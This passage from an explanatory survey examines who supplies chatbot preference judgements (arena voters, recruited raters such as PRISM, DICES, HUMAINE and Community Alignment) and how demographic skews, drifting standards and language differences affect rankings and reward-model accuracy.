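Chiang and colleagues expected their visitors to be mainly "LLM hobbyists and researchers" keen to try the latest models. They did not measure this, and the released votes include no demographic information that could test it. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, also describe the visitors as leaning towards developers.

English made up 77% and Chinese 5% of the site's conversations through January 2024. Singh and colleagues found that the share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025.

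LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* introduced a release of 140,000 conversations from April to July 2025, the newest set of votes Khalaf and colleagues could use. They kept 37,109 votes on 23 models in the four most common languages. Of these, 71% were on English prompts, 13% Polish, 10% Russian and 7% Chinese. Spanish and French have far more speakers than Polish, but neither was among the top four.

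The mix of tasks is harder to summarise. Chiang and colleagues sorted prompts into 600 clusters by meaning, and the largest, on writing poetry, held only about 1% of the prompts. The prompts are therefore varied, but dozens of small programming clusters could still add up to a large share. A 2025 release of about 24,000 votes on models that search the web includes labels for each visitor's purpose. Of the votes in the four most common categories, 33% were for looking up a fact, 30% for combining information from several sources, 19% for recommendations and 18% for analysis.

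Most voters vote only a few times. The last row of the table is from *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026).

| Period | Votes | Voters | Votes per voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| April to July 2023 | About 53,000 | About 19,000 | 2.8 |
| April 2023 to January 2024 | 243,329 | 90,051 | 2.7 |
| May 2023 to August 2024 | 1,795,852 | 491,867 | 3.7 |

These studies identify voters mainly by network address, which has the same problems as in WildChat. They also leave out visitors who didn't vote. More than a million people had visited the site by March 2024, about eleven times the number who had voted by January. That ratio is close to Nielsen's rule that a tenth of users contribute, although some visitors came to chat with a single model and had nothing to vote on.

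In the part of the data that Chen and colleagues analysed most closely, the most active 1% of voters cast 22% of the votes, or roughly 55 to 70 votes each, compared with about 2.5 for everyone else. These frequent voters seem to have rejected both answers only slightly more often than other voters (about 18.5% of the time compared with 16.7%), so including them raised the overall rejection rate by just 0.4 points. Their tastes may still differ in ways this rate doesn't measure.

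Chiang and colleagues also checked how carefully visitors vote. They asked graduate students to fact-check the answers in 160 comparisons between GPT-4-Turbo and each of two weaker models, without knowing which model wrote which. The students agreed with visitors 73–83% of the time and with each other 79–90% of the time. They preferred GPT-4-Turbo more often than visitors did. Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the gap to visitors making mistakes or overlooking factual errors. A reward model trained on these votes could therefore score answers too highly when they read well but are wrong.

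### Whether the voters changed or their standards did

If more people complain about a chatbot, the chatbot may have got worse, different people may be judging it, or the same people may have come to expect more. Chen and colleagues tried to separate these explanations using 1,260,967 votes on pairs of models whose published versions stayed fixed. They estimated how the share of "both are bad" votes changed over time:

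chance of "both are bad" = α(pair) + β × months

The term α(pair) accounts for how good the two models are, so β measures only how verdicts on the same two models changed. The share rose by 1.71 percentage points a month from May 2023 to August 2024 and averaged 17.1%. It rose in all fourteen pairs that had plenty of votes in both years, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

The researchers then repeated the estimate for narrower comparisons:

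| Votes compared | Change per month, in points |
|---|---|
| All votes on the same pair | +1.71 |
| Votes by the same voter, over at least a month | +1.90 |
| Votes by the same voter on the same pair, over a month apart | +2.30 |
| Each voter's first vote, by date of arrival | +1.25 |

Voters became harsher than they had been in their own earlier votes, so harsher people replacing more lenient ones can't explain the whole rise. Newcomers were also harsher from their first vote. They may have used better models elsewhere, or the site may have begun to attract fussier people, but the data aren't enough to tell which.

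The main rival explanation is that voters' questions got harder. Adjusting for each prompt's language, subject and difficulty hardly changes the result, and the rise was still 1.30 points a month for easy English prompts. But the voting records contain no text, so the researchers couldn't compare verdicts on identical prompts. The closest substitute was a set of frequently repeated prompts, where the estimate was 1.61 with a standard error of 0.96, too uncertain to rule out no change. The records also don't show whether voters demanded better answers or just read them more closely.

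Choices between the two answers were steadier. When voters picked a winner, they picked the stronger model about two thirds of the time, with no trend during 2024, although the share fell in 2023, when there were few votes. Rising standards should therefore affect a developer who trains on such choices less than one who trains on thumbs up and down, where users judge a single answer against their own expectations. This is an inference, because Chen and colleagues didn't study thumbs ratings.

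People who had already voted at least ten times were also 2.56 percentage points more likely than less experienced voters to reject both answers on the same pair in the same month. A set of absolute ratings could therefore look harsher simply because regular users supplied more of the ratings.

Chen and colleagues propose keeping some models on the site unchanged, measuring the monthly drift in votes on them, and subtracting it from votes on other models. They tested this on 18 models. For each one, they estimated the drift from pairs that didn't include that model. The correction reduced the average rise from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. Although the method corrects for the date of a vote, it doesn't correct for who cast it.

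### What a model gains from arena data

Singh and colleagues tested how much training on arena data helps a developer do well on arena prompts. They trained three copies of a small model from Cohere, an AI company where several of the researchers work. Each copy was trained on the same amount of data, but they varied the share that came from Chatbot Arena. GPT-4o then compared each copy's answers with those of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult English prompts from the arena.

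| Share of training data from the arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell slightly. Singh and colleagues conclude that the gains are specific to the arena. One reason may be that prompts recur there, since 7.3% of those from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025.

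The MMLU result is weaker evidence than it looks, because a multiple-choice test doesn't measure whether other chatbot users would like the answers. A better test would use requests from people who have never visited an arena. The researchers also trained the copies to imitate answers, without a reward model, so the experiment is better evidence about the effect of the arena's mix of prompts than about its voters' preferences.

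In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, the site's operators at LMArena welcomed the feedback and promised improvements. In the version that Arena now hosts, they also dismiss a claim as "not representative of Chatbot Arena" and unsupported by evidence. That objection would be partly valid for this experiment, because no visitor voted on the three copies' answers. Singh and colleagues anticipated it, saying that ArenaHard's rankings closely match the arena's. But a benchmark can rank existing models correctly and still exaggerate the gains of a model trained on similar prompts.

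Companies tune models to win votes. In April 2025, the operators of one voting site said that Meta should have made it clearer that its experimental Llama 4 entry was customised "to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). They didn't specify in the statement whose preferences Meta used.

### An arena run by the French government

Chatbot Arena was started by AI researchers writing for other people interested in AI, and its visitors partly reflect that origin. The French Ministry of Culture and the government's digital directorate opened an arena for the general public in October 2024. Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026) explain in *compar:IA* that the site avoids technical language, requires no account and shows an estimate of the energy each answer used. Visitors can react to individual messages or vote on the whole conversation.

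By February 2026, compar:IA had collected over 600,000 prompts and 250,000 votes. About 89% of the data was in French and 9% in English. French is scarce in LMSYS-Chat-1M, so developers now have far more data on which answers French speakers prefer.

The new host's site, compar:IA, has its own skew toward science and education. Natural science and technology accounted for 18% of topic labels and education for 14%. Termignon and colleagues suggest that heavy use in schools and universities may explain this. The site's planned growth will probably reinforce the skew, because PIX, a national platform for digital skills, has added compar:IA to its AI course and expects more than 1.5 million students to use it in 2026. If one in six of those students voted once, they would cast as many votes as the site had collected by February of that year.

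Other gaps resemble those on Chatbot Arena. Termignon and colleagues say that visitors tend to be people already interested in AI or digital tools, and that recruiting through schools and institutions strengthens this tendency. They also think professional use is under-represented, because people are reluctant to paste confidential work into a site that may publish any prompt. The site's emphasis on French may lead people to ask more about French culture than they do elsewhere.

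Nobody can measure how large most of these skews are, because the site collects no age, occupation, education or location and keeps only short-term session identifiers. This protects visitors and makes it easier to take part, but it rules out post-stratification by demographic group. Developers also couldn't reliably cap each person's votes, since someone who returns the next week may look like a new visitor.

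Before publishing conversations, the site removes about 5% of them entirely because a program detects personal information in them. Requests about family, health or job applications are probably more likely to contain such information, so the filter may leave personal topics even more underrepresented in the published data.

### When voters in different languages disagree

Khalaf and colleagues looked for disagreements between groups of voters in Chatbot Arena's 2025 votes. They grouped voters by the language of their prompts, the only grouping possible with the released data. For each pair of models, they calculated the chance that two languages, drawn at random in proportion to their votes, favoured opposite models. In the five most disputed pairs, that chance was between 42% and 47%.

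These rates sound more dramatic than they are. Their published values match a simple formula:

reversal rate = 2s(1 − s)

Here s is the share of the pair's votes from languages that favour the first model. The rate can't exceed 50%, and it depends on how many votes each side cast, not on how strongly its voters preferred their model. In the most disputed pair, English voters favoured a version of Anthropic's Opus 4, while Chinese, Polish and Russian voters favoured Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. English voters cast 54 of the 86 votes, so the rate is 2 × 0.63 × 0.37 = 47%. Under the paper's written definition, the same language can't be drawn twice, which would raise the figure to 85%, but the paper's results don't apply this rule.

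The counts are also tiny, with only five of those 86 votes on Chinese prompts and ten on Russian ones, and the researchers picked out the most disputed of 253 possible pairs. If voters in every language chose at random, English would still disagree with all three other languages in about one pair in eight, or about 32 pairs. The five examples illustrate reversals but are poor evidence that reversals are common.

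Polish voters may favor Gemini 2.0 Flash over Opus 4 simply because it writes better Polish, so differences in votes between languages don't prove that their speakers have different tastes. A reward model could learn this difference in quality from enough Polish votes, so the remedy would be to collect more of them rather than reweight the voters.

Khalaf and colleagues' own remedy is the mix of models mentioned earlier, which they call a robust lottery. They choose a number ρ between 0 and 1, the largest fraction of the total weight that might really belong to other groups. If w₀ holds the groups' shares of the votes, the method considers every alternative set of shares w for which

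½ Σ |w_k − w₀_k| ≤ ρ

It then finds the mix of models with the highest win rate against the strongest opponent under the least favourable language shares. When ρ is 0, the method uses the language shares in the votes unchanged and recommends only Gemini 2.5 Pro. When ρ is 1, any single language could make up the whole public, and the method splits its recommendation among Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Opus 4.

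The researchers held back a fifth of the votes to test the mixes. As ρ increased, the win rate rose in the languages where it had been lowest and fell modestly where it had been highest. The results also became more stable, with the gap between the win rate on the votes used to choose the mix and the win rate on the held-back votes shrinking from about six percentage points to two.

The method doesn't require knowing each group's true share of the public, which makes it useful for a self-selected crowd. But it can account only for groups that someone has recorded. If programmers and teachers who both write in English want different answers, researchers can't tell the two groups apart in Chatbot Arena's released votes. They can look for disagreements of that kind in data from HUMAINE, a comparison project that recruits its raters and records their backgrounds.

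## Preference studies that record who the raters are

Public arenas collect votes from self-selected visitors without recording their backgrounds. To find out whether groups prefer different answers, researchers have to recruit raters, ask about their backgrounds, and collect their judgements. These studies provide the best evidence on the size of the gap between two groups' preferences, which is p₁ − p₂ in the error formula.

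### Who asks about what

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), using Prolific in late 2023. At least 600 of them belonged to two samples, one British and one American, that roughly matched the census on age, gender and ethnicity. Everyone spoke English, and the full sample skewed White, Western and educated.

Participants first filled in a survey about their background and what they wanted from a chatbot. The researchers then asked each person to have six conversations: two about anything, two about something that mattered to them, and two about something controversial where they lived. Up to four of 21 language models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The highest-rated model then continued the conversation. This produced 8,011 conversations.

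A program sorted 70% of the opening messages into 22 topics. For each topic, Kirk and colleagues estimated how much a person's gender, age, birthplace, ethnicity and religion affected how likely they were to raise it. About 11% of these estimates were statistically significant, compared with the roughly 1% expected by chance alone. Women and non-binary people raised gender and LGBTQ+ issues more than men did, older people asked more about elections and travel, and Americans asked about abortion more than people in any other region did.

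Most topics drew a wide mix of people. Kirk and colleagues found that 84% of small clusters of very similar messages were at least as diverse as a random draw. Aggregation bias is most likely in these clusters. In one, seven religious and seven irreligious people had asked whether God exists. They also found that people rated answers differently even when their messages were the same.

The opening survey suggests that disagreement is most likely over values. Participants mostly agreed that answers should be factual, fluent and helpful, and rated the importance of these qualities at 86 to 89 out of 100 on average. Their ratings for value alignment averaged 54 and varied widely, so some people want a chatbot to share their values and others don't care.

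### Whose favourite model wins

The researchers compared rankings of the 21 models using 6,669 conversations from 1,246 people who had held equal numbers of each type of conversation. Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher among participants from Africa than overall, a small Llama model ranked seven places lower in Asia, and Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower in the United States.

Some of this movement is probably chance. The researchers drew random samples of 100 people, and these gave noisy results in which the top ten models scored similarly. At most 900 participants came from outside the British and American samples, and they were spread over several continents, so each regional ranking depends on a small group. Rankings also varied with the type of conversation. Zephyr did well on controversial subjects and poorly when people could talk about anything, while Claude 2 did the reverse.

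Kirk and colleagues used the same method to rank models from PRISM and Chatbot Arena votes, and found that OpenAI's GPT models did significantly worse in PRISM. The raters were different, but so were the topics, since arena visitors ask for more help with coding and other tasks. Kirk and colleagues also instructed PRISM's models to keep their answers to 50 words, which would have hurt any model that usually wins votes with long answers.

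A further experiment tested how the choice of raters affects everyone else:

1. Draw a sample of people, such as 100 men or 100 people representative of the country.
2. Find the model with the highest average rating in that sample.
3. Measure how well that model suits the whole population, and groups left out of the sample.
4. Repeat many times and compare the results.

Models chosen by small samples of raters more often suited the population badly. In the US data, models chosen by samples of only men suited the population worse than models chosen by samples drawn from everyone. Models chosen by samples of 100 White people suited the population as a whole slightly better than those chosen by representative samples of 100, but they suited non-White people worse.

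Even the most popular model in the US sample had only a 45% chance of being someone's favourite when shown beside three others, compared with 25% if people had chosen at random. The experiment concerns choosing among finished models, so it doesn't show what happens when a developer trains a reward model on one group's ratings.

### Safety ratings by age, gender and ethnicity

People may disagree more about what a chatbot should refuse to say than about which answer is more useful. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) contains safety ratings of conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something harmful. In one part of the dataset, every rater judged all 350 conversations. The researchers recruited 123 people in the United States, aiming for equal numbers in each combination of three age groups and four ethnic groups, and later removed 19 for careless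 work.

Removing raters can hide real disagreement if the people removed simply held unusual views. Here the researchers removed six of 29 Black raters and five of 30 White raters, which barely changed the balance between the two groups.

Each rater answered 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation, politics and policy violations, and the researchers counted a conversation as unsafe for that rater if any answer was "yes". About 60% of the ratings were safe and 33% were unsafe. The majority of raters disagreed with a safety expert on 34% of conversations, and the expert was stricter in nearly all of these. A company that replaced its experts with a majority vote of ordinary people would therefore get a more permissive standard, even if those people were perfectly representative.

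*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) analyses these ratings together with those from the other part of the dataset, which included raters in India. It illustrates the disagreement with an exchange in which a user suggests looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully replies that it will wait. The table shows how many of the 104 remaining American raters called this unsafe.

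| Group | Raters | Called it unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| White | 25 | 36% |
| Black | 23 | 70% |
| Generation Z | 49 | 55% |
| Generation X or older | 27 | 67% |
| Men | 47 | 55% |
| Women | 57 | 61% |

The gap between Black and White raters is larger than chance would probably produce in a single conversation, but the researchers chose this conversation from a large set. The gaps by age and gender could easily be due to chance.

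Across all 1,340 conversations, Homan and colleagues found no clear effect of ethnicity on its own, but differences appeared when they combined it with gender. South Asian women were more likely than White raters to call a conversation unsafe, and East Asian women were less likely. The researchers would have missed much of this if they had compared raters only by gender or only by ethnicity. Some combinations had very few people. The finding that Indigenous raters reacted most strongly to extreme content, for example, depends on ten people.

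Homan and colleagues call age a strong predictor but report its direction inconsistently. In the discussion and a chart caption, they write that younger raters gave more unsafe ratings, but in the results they write that older raters gave fewer safe ones. Anyone using the age effect should first rerun the analysis on the published data.

### When the answers on offer are too alike

Raters can only express a preference if the answers differ in a way they care about. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, tested whether answers usually differ in this way. The team, mostly at Meta, surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The polling company YouGov recruited a nationally representative sample in each country.

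Each participant saw 20 everyday prompts with four answers to each. The researchers had picked three of the answers to differ in values. Most sets contrasted traditional with secular values, or security with self-expression. For example, someone who tells a chatbot about a bereavement might prefer a reply that draws on faith or one that doesn't mention faith.

People within every country differed widely in the values they chose, although most scored near the middle. Some of this spread is chance, because each person's score on either contrast came from about seven choices. With so few choices, a person with no leaning could easily look traditional.

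The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 language models. Nearly all of the English answers leaned towards secular and self-expressive values, and their range covered only 41% of participants' scores. Asking one model for several answers didn't help much. On average, only 15% of four-answer sets included at least one traditional answer, and 30% included one that stressed security.

The range of answers raters are shown limits what a reward model can learn from any group of raters. If all four answers to a bereaved user are secular, a religious rater can only pick the least bad one, and the training data will record a preference between two secular answers. Recruiting more religious raters wouldn't fix that. Products that ask users to choose between two answers from one model probably have the same problem.

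Zhang and colleagues confirmed this by having GPT-4o, instead of people, label answers to PRISM's prompts. GPT-4o always preferred answers that fit one chosen set of values, and the researchers trained two Llama models on its labels. Training on the original answers, which came from 21 different models, barely moved the Llama models towards those values, even though the labels followed a consistent rule. The researchers then had a single model write four answers at once, with instructions to represent "diverse values". Llama models fine-tuned on labels for these answers beat their original versions in about 70–90% of comparisons. GPT-4o also judged the results, so the figures measure how well the models learned the values as GPT-4o applied them, which may differ from how people would.

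The team used this method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 paid annotators from the same five countries. 66% of the comparisons are in languages other than English. A subset of 2,215 annotators is balanced by age, gender and ethnicity within each country. For 2,582 prompts, at least ten people judged the same set of answers, so researchers can measure disagreement on a single question.

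### HUMAINE and the gap between age groups

The largest of these studies of chatbot preferences, *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026), most closely resembles an arena, but with recruited raters. The project, called HUMAINE, collected judgements of 28 models from 23,404 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. All three researchers work for Prolific, a company that recruits research participants and so benefits if people conclude that recruited samples are better than self-selected ones. They have published the data, so others can check the results.

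The researchers set targets for 22 groups defined by country combined with age, ethnicity or political affiliation. Participants chose their own subject and sent each message to two unnamed models. After at least three turns, they picked a winner or declared a tie on five questions, including which model was better overall. The 119,890 judgements amount to about 24,000 comparisons, or roughly one per participant, so a small group of heavy users could not dominate the ranking as it could with live feedback.

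The statistical model extends the Bradley–Terry formula to allow for ties and for differences between groups. Each language model i has a general skill θᵢ plus adjustments u for the rater's age, ethnicity and politics. When a rater compares models i and j, the advantage of i is

η = θᵢ − θⱼ + (Δuᵢ − Δuⱼ) / √3

Here Δuᵢ is the sum of the three adjustments for that rater. Dividing by √3 keeps the combined effect of three traits on the same scale as the effect of one. The chances of each result are then

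P(i wins) = e^η / Z, P(tie) = ν / Z, P(j wins) = e^(−η) / Z, where Z = e^η + e^(−η) + ν

A larger ν makes ties more common. To post-stratify, the researchers replace each rater's own adjustments with an average in which every group counts according to its share of the population:

population skill = θᵢ + (1/√3) Σ w_g u_g

The sum runs over all the age, ethnic and political groups, and w_g is a group's population share.

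Suppose a model has an age adjustment of +0.3 among young adults, 0 among the middle-aged and −0.3 among older people, and its rival has the same general skill and no adjustments. If 60% of the feedback came from the young, 30% from the middle-aged and 10% from the old, the average adjustment would be +0.15, and the model would win about 54% of comparisons that didn't end in a tie. If the same opinions were weighted to match a population that was 30% young, 30% middle-aged and 40% old, the average would be −0.03, and the model would win about 49%, putting its rival slightly ahead.

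This calculation assumes that the effects of the three traits add together, so it would miss cases where one trait changes the effect of another, as happened among South Asian and East Asian women in the safety ratings. Petrova and colleagues also didn't adjust for gender, education or how much people use chatbots.

They measured disagreement as the average difference between a model's rank within a group and its overall rank. The difference was 2.8 places for age, 1.5 for political affiliation and 1.3 for ethnicity. Magistral Medium, from the French company Mistral, ranked first among Americans aged 18–34 and fifth among those aged 55 and over. In the United Kingdom, it ranked second in the younger group and tenth in the older one.

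Rank differences exaggerate disagreement when models are nearly equal, because a tiny change in score can move a model several places. Many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable. Each group supplied between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons, so the average model appeared in fewer than 200 comparisons per group. But the groups were of similar size for all three traits, so chance alone is unlikely to explain why the shift was about twice as large for age as for the other two.

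It is less clear that the age gap reflects taste, and only a difference in taste would lead to aggregation bias. Participants chose what to talk about. If older people asked more about health and younger people more about creative projects, each group might have preferred the model that was better at its topics. Petrova and colleagues recorded the topic of every conversation, so they could test this by comparing age groups within a single topic.

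Older participants also declared more ties. They rated 12.5% of comparisons an overall tie, compared with 9.7% for the youngest group. When judging which model did the task better, they declared a tie 39% of the time, compared with 32% for the youngest group. If a developer discards ties before training, as is common with preference pairs, slightly more of older people's judgements are lost.

Despite this disagreement, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall, and the analysis gave it a 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28 models. It ranked first among older people in both countries and on all five questions. Khalaf and colleagues' method also picked it from Chatbot Arena's votes when they left the language shares unchanged. A self-selected crowd and a recruited sample can therefore agree on a clear winner. The choice of voters matters more further down the ranking, where the models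 are closer.

### How much demographics explain

Model rankings can differ between groups even if most disagreement is between individuals within the same group. So the rank changes in PRISM and HUMAINE don't show how much of the variation in people's judgements comes from age, gender or ethnicity, and no published figure for chatbot preferences seems to isolate that share.

Homan and colleagues' safety study comes closest to estimating how much of the variation in ratings is due to demographics. In its main analysis, the measured traits accounted for 28–30% of the variation, but that figure includes the effect of which of three rounds of data collection a rating came from. The round made the largest difference, probably because the third used more harmful conversations. The demographic share must therefore be well below 28%, though the published results don't show by how much.

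Studies of other kinds of taste suggest that individual differences are large. *The shape of individual differences in judgment* (2026) breaks down the variation in several collections of ratings. For photographs, 26% of the variation came from some pictures being more popular than others, while 49% remained after accounting for such general tendencies. For jokes, the figures were 8% and 60%. That remainder would include any differences in taste between age or ethnic groups, along with purely personal taste and people's inconsistency.

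Much of what looks like personal taste may be inconsistency. In a third collection, people rated the same smells twice, and their leftover ratings correlated at only 0.31, so about two thirds of the apparent personal taste in smells was unstable. Ratings of chatbot answers might be steadier, since people can give reasons for them, but a single thumbs-down probably also contains a lot of noise.

Research on offensive language has found similar results. *Who and What?* (2026) tested which rater traits predicted toxicity ratings in three splits of the data. Only two did so in all three: whether the rater was fine with seeing the particular post, and whether they thought a website should remove it. Age, gender and other demographic traits did not predict the ratings consistently.

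That comparison can understate the effect of demographics. Asking whether a post should be removed is almost the same as asking whether it is toxic, so the two answers should match. If Black raters are more likely to want a racist post removed, race will add little to a statistical model that already includes each rater's answer about removal, even though race influenced the rating.

*Beyond Demographics* (2025) raises a different problem with studies that attribute differences in ratings to demographics. Some found that a program predicted ratings better when given the raters' traits, but they didn't check whether it would have done as well with only an ID for each rater. The traits may just have helped the program tell individual raters apart. The paper also notes that group effects seem strongest when the content concerns the group, as when LGBTQ raters judge homophobic posts. The lynching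 example fits this pattern, but group effects would probably be weaker for something like a recipe.

Group differences can change a result even when they account for a small share of the variation. Suppose 60% of one group and 40% of an equally large group prefer answer A to answer B. Group membership then accounts for only 4% of the variation in their choices, because many people disagree with their own group's majority. But a reward model trained only on the first group would favour A, and one trained only on the second would favour B. Even in the lynching example, where the gap is 34 points, ethnicity accounts for only about 12% of the variation among Black and White raters.

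Personal tastes largely cancel out in a reward model unless a few people supply most of the feedback. If individual differences are as large for chatbot answers as for photographs, a developer may gain as much from capping how much feedback each person gives as from balancing age and gender. Differences between groups would still matter on subjects such as race, religion and politics, where they are probably largest and where people disagree about whether a chatbot should take a position.

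### People missing from paid pools

PRISM and HUMAINE both recruited through Prolific, and people who do paid tasks online are unusually likely to use chatbots. In *Attention to Non-Adopters*, Zhou, Gligorić and colleagues (2025) surveyed 500 Americans on Prolific in September 2025 and found that fewer than 5% had never used a chatbot. They compare this with Pew's finding that 66% of US adults had never used ChatGPT as of June 2025. Some of those adults had used another chatbot, but that could explain only a small part of the gap.

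HUMAINE's census weights give people over 55 their proper share of the total, but they don't correct for which people over 55 work on Prolific. Those who do are probably much keener on chatbots than others their age. If they judge answers more like young users do, the real age gap could be larger than 2.8 places.

To see how non-users differ, Zhou and colleagues surveyed 94 people who used chatbots at least a few times a week and 136 who used them rarely or never. They asked everyone to choose the three most important kinds of task in their lives. People who rarely or never used chatbots were more than four times as likely as frequent users to choose physical tasks and 60% more likely to choose caring for others. Frequent users were more likely to choose creative work, writing and reading, and finding their way around technology.

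The researchers also interviewed 23 people who rarely or never used chatbots. They wanted help with insurance policies, pensions, immigration rules, arranging care and booking a dentist through a website that didn't work. Several said they would like to use a chatbot if someone showed them how. The interviewees seem more open to chatbots than the non-users in Pew's survey, whose most common reason for not using them was lack of interest, but people who agree to an hour-long interview about technology are probably more curious about it than most.

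These results suggest a coverage gap in the tasks that non-users care about. They provide little evidence about aggregation bias, because Zhou and colleagues asked people which tasks mattered, not which answers they preferred.

They propose giving non-users' judgements more weight when building training data. They cite a method called jury learning, in which a developer decides which groups make up an imaginary jury and how much each counts. The developer could also give more weight to people who rarely appear in conversation records, and invite people who don't appear at all to help design tests.

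Weighting alone would work badly with a pool as skewed as Prolific's. Suppose half the public doesn't use chatbots and a developer has 500 raters, of whom 25 are non-users. Each non-user would need a weight of 10 and everyone else a weight of about 0.5. By the usual survey formula, the 500 raters would provide about as much information as 95 equally weighted ones, and 25 people who signed up for online work would represent half the public.

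Recruiting more non-users would be better and needn't be difficult. For their own survey, Zhou and colleagues turned away some of the regular users who applied, until the two groups were closer in size. Screening costs money and still reaches only non-users who are comfortable with a website. To reach the rest, a developer would have to recruit by post, as Pew does, and show people printed answers or read them aloud.

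## Tests of reward models across tasks, languages and opinions

Researchers can test a reward model directly by giving it a prompt with a better and a worse answer and checking which it scores higher. In *RewardBench* (2024), the first widely used test of this kind, accuracy is the share of pairs the model gets right, so guessing would score 50%. Low accuracy on one kind of task or in one language may point to a coverage gap. Opinion questions have no right answer, so researchers compare the model's scores with the opinions of different groups.

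Most publicly available reward models were trained on judgements from paid annotators or other AI systems, not from a chatbot's users. Testing them can show how skewed judgements affect a reward model, but not how they affected the one in a particular product.

### Accuracy by kind of task

The best reward models now get nearly every pair in the original RewardBench right, according to *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026). Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built a harder test, *RewardBench 2*, which researchers were still using in September 2026, for example in *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026). *RewardBench 2* has 1,865 prompts, most with one right answer and three wrong ones, so guessing would score 25%.

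The best model tested, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, picked the right answer 98% of the time when the wrong ones were off-topic. It scored 97% on safety, 85% on factual accuracy and 78% on mathematics. It scored 66% on prompts with a precise instruction, such as answering without the letter "u", and some otherwise strong models scored below 40% on these.

These differences don't prove a coverage gap, because some tasks are harder than others. Malik and colleagues produced the off-topic answers by altering the prompt, which probably makes those answers easy to spot. Checking an answer for one letter is hard for models that read text in chunks of several letters. Comparing how reward models with different training data perform on the same task is more informative.

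The test's prompts are skewed too. About 70% come from real chatbot conversations, mostly unpublished ones from WildChat. The researchers filtered them heavily, but people who never used WildChat couldn't contribute any of these prompts. A high score is therefore weaker evidence that a reward model works well on those people's requests.

Standard reward models do much worse when the better answer is a matter of taste. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) tested reward models on 1,800 pairs of texts in English and Chinese, after removing differences in grammar, factual accuracy and length. Standard models, which produce only a score, got 52.7% right, barely better than guessing. Generative reward models, which write out their reasoning before judging, got 81.8%. People's choices were therefore fairly predictable, and the standard models failed because of their design or what they had learned.

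Predicting one person's taste is even harder. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), the best model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, scored no higher than 76% in any subject area. One smaller reward model scored 75% on society and culture but 66% on art and entertainment. Models given no information about the user can still beat chance, because people's tastes partly overlap.

### Accuracy by language

*M-RewardBench* (Gureja, Miranda and colleagues, 2024) translated RewardBench from English into 22 other languages with Google Translate and removed faulty items after people checked the translations. Outside English, language models prompted to act as judges lost about 3% of their accuracy on average, while reward models that output a score and models trained with DPO lost more than 8%.

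The table gives the widest gaps among the leading models in each test, with GPT-4 Turbo for comparison. The first row comes from Malik and colleagues and the others from Gureja and colleagues.

| Model | Guessing | Highest accuracy | Lowest accuracy | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 25% | Safety, 96.9% | Precise instructions, 37.5% | 59.4 |
| Tülu 2 13B DPO | 50% | German, 73.6% | Persian, 57.5% | 16.1 |
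| URM Llama 3.1 8B | 50% | Spanish, 79.8% | Hebrew, 64.0% | 15.8 |
| BTRM Qwen 2 7B | 50% | Portuguese, 75.5% | Greek, 60.5% | 15.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | French, 85.2% | Persian, 81.9% | 3.3 |

Most reward models learn mainly from English judgements but still score well above chance in nearly every language, so much of what they learn transfers. It transfers least well for ordinary conversation. URM lost 21 points on chat prompts outside English but only seven on reasoning, perhaps because whether a calculation is correct depends less on the language.

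The pretrained model also seems to matter. URM scored 73% in Greek and 64% in Hebrew, while BTRM scored 61% in Greek and 70% in Hebrew. A shortage of Greek or Hebrew judgements alone wouldn't explain why the weaker language differs between the two models. They started from different language models, Llama and Qwen, which may have seen different amounts of each language before preference training. Their preference data may also have differed.

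Part of the language gap may come from the tests, since Gureja and colleagues found that reward models scored higher on better translations. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) reports similar evidence for language models. On one test, GPT-5 scored 17.6% lower in French than in English, and some models did worse in French than in Swahili or Telugu. French is abundant online, so a faulty translation is a more plausible explanation than a lack of training data.

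*CroCo* (2026) reports that two newer models, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, beat the earlier ones on M-RewardBench. But that test may understate the problem worldwide, because it includes no low-resource languages, which have little text available for training. *Lost in Translation* (2026) added Kazakh for this reason when it used the same set of languages to test models that judge images and text.

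### Higher scores for the same answer

A reward model can rank answers correctly in every language and still give one language higher scores than another. In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) gave four reward models and four prompted judges the same questions and answers in 23 languages. Hindi, Hebrew and Arabic versions tended to get the highest scores, and English, French and Italian versions the lowest. The reward models tended to give higher scores to languages with less web text (a rank correlation of −0.81, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship).

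This matters when a developer uses one cut-off for all languages, for example to filter out unsafe answers. On the safety questions, one Skywork model ranked pairs correctly 93% of the time in English and 87% in Ukrainian. But with a shared cut-off, 23% of the English answers passed, compared with 67% of the Ukrainian ones. One bad answer, which accepted the premise that free speech leads to hate speech, scored −4.5 in English and +3.6 in Ukrainian.

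Such a shift can survive training partly because the Bradley–Terry formula compares only answers to the same prompt. Unless the training data includes comparisons across languages, it doesn't tie Ukrainian scores to English ones. But the prompted judges also showed the shift, so the formula can't be the only cause.

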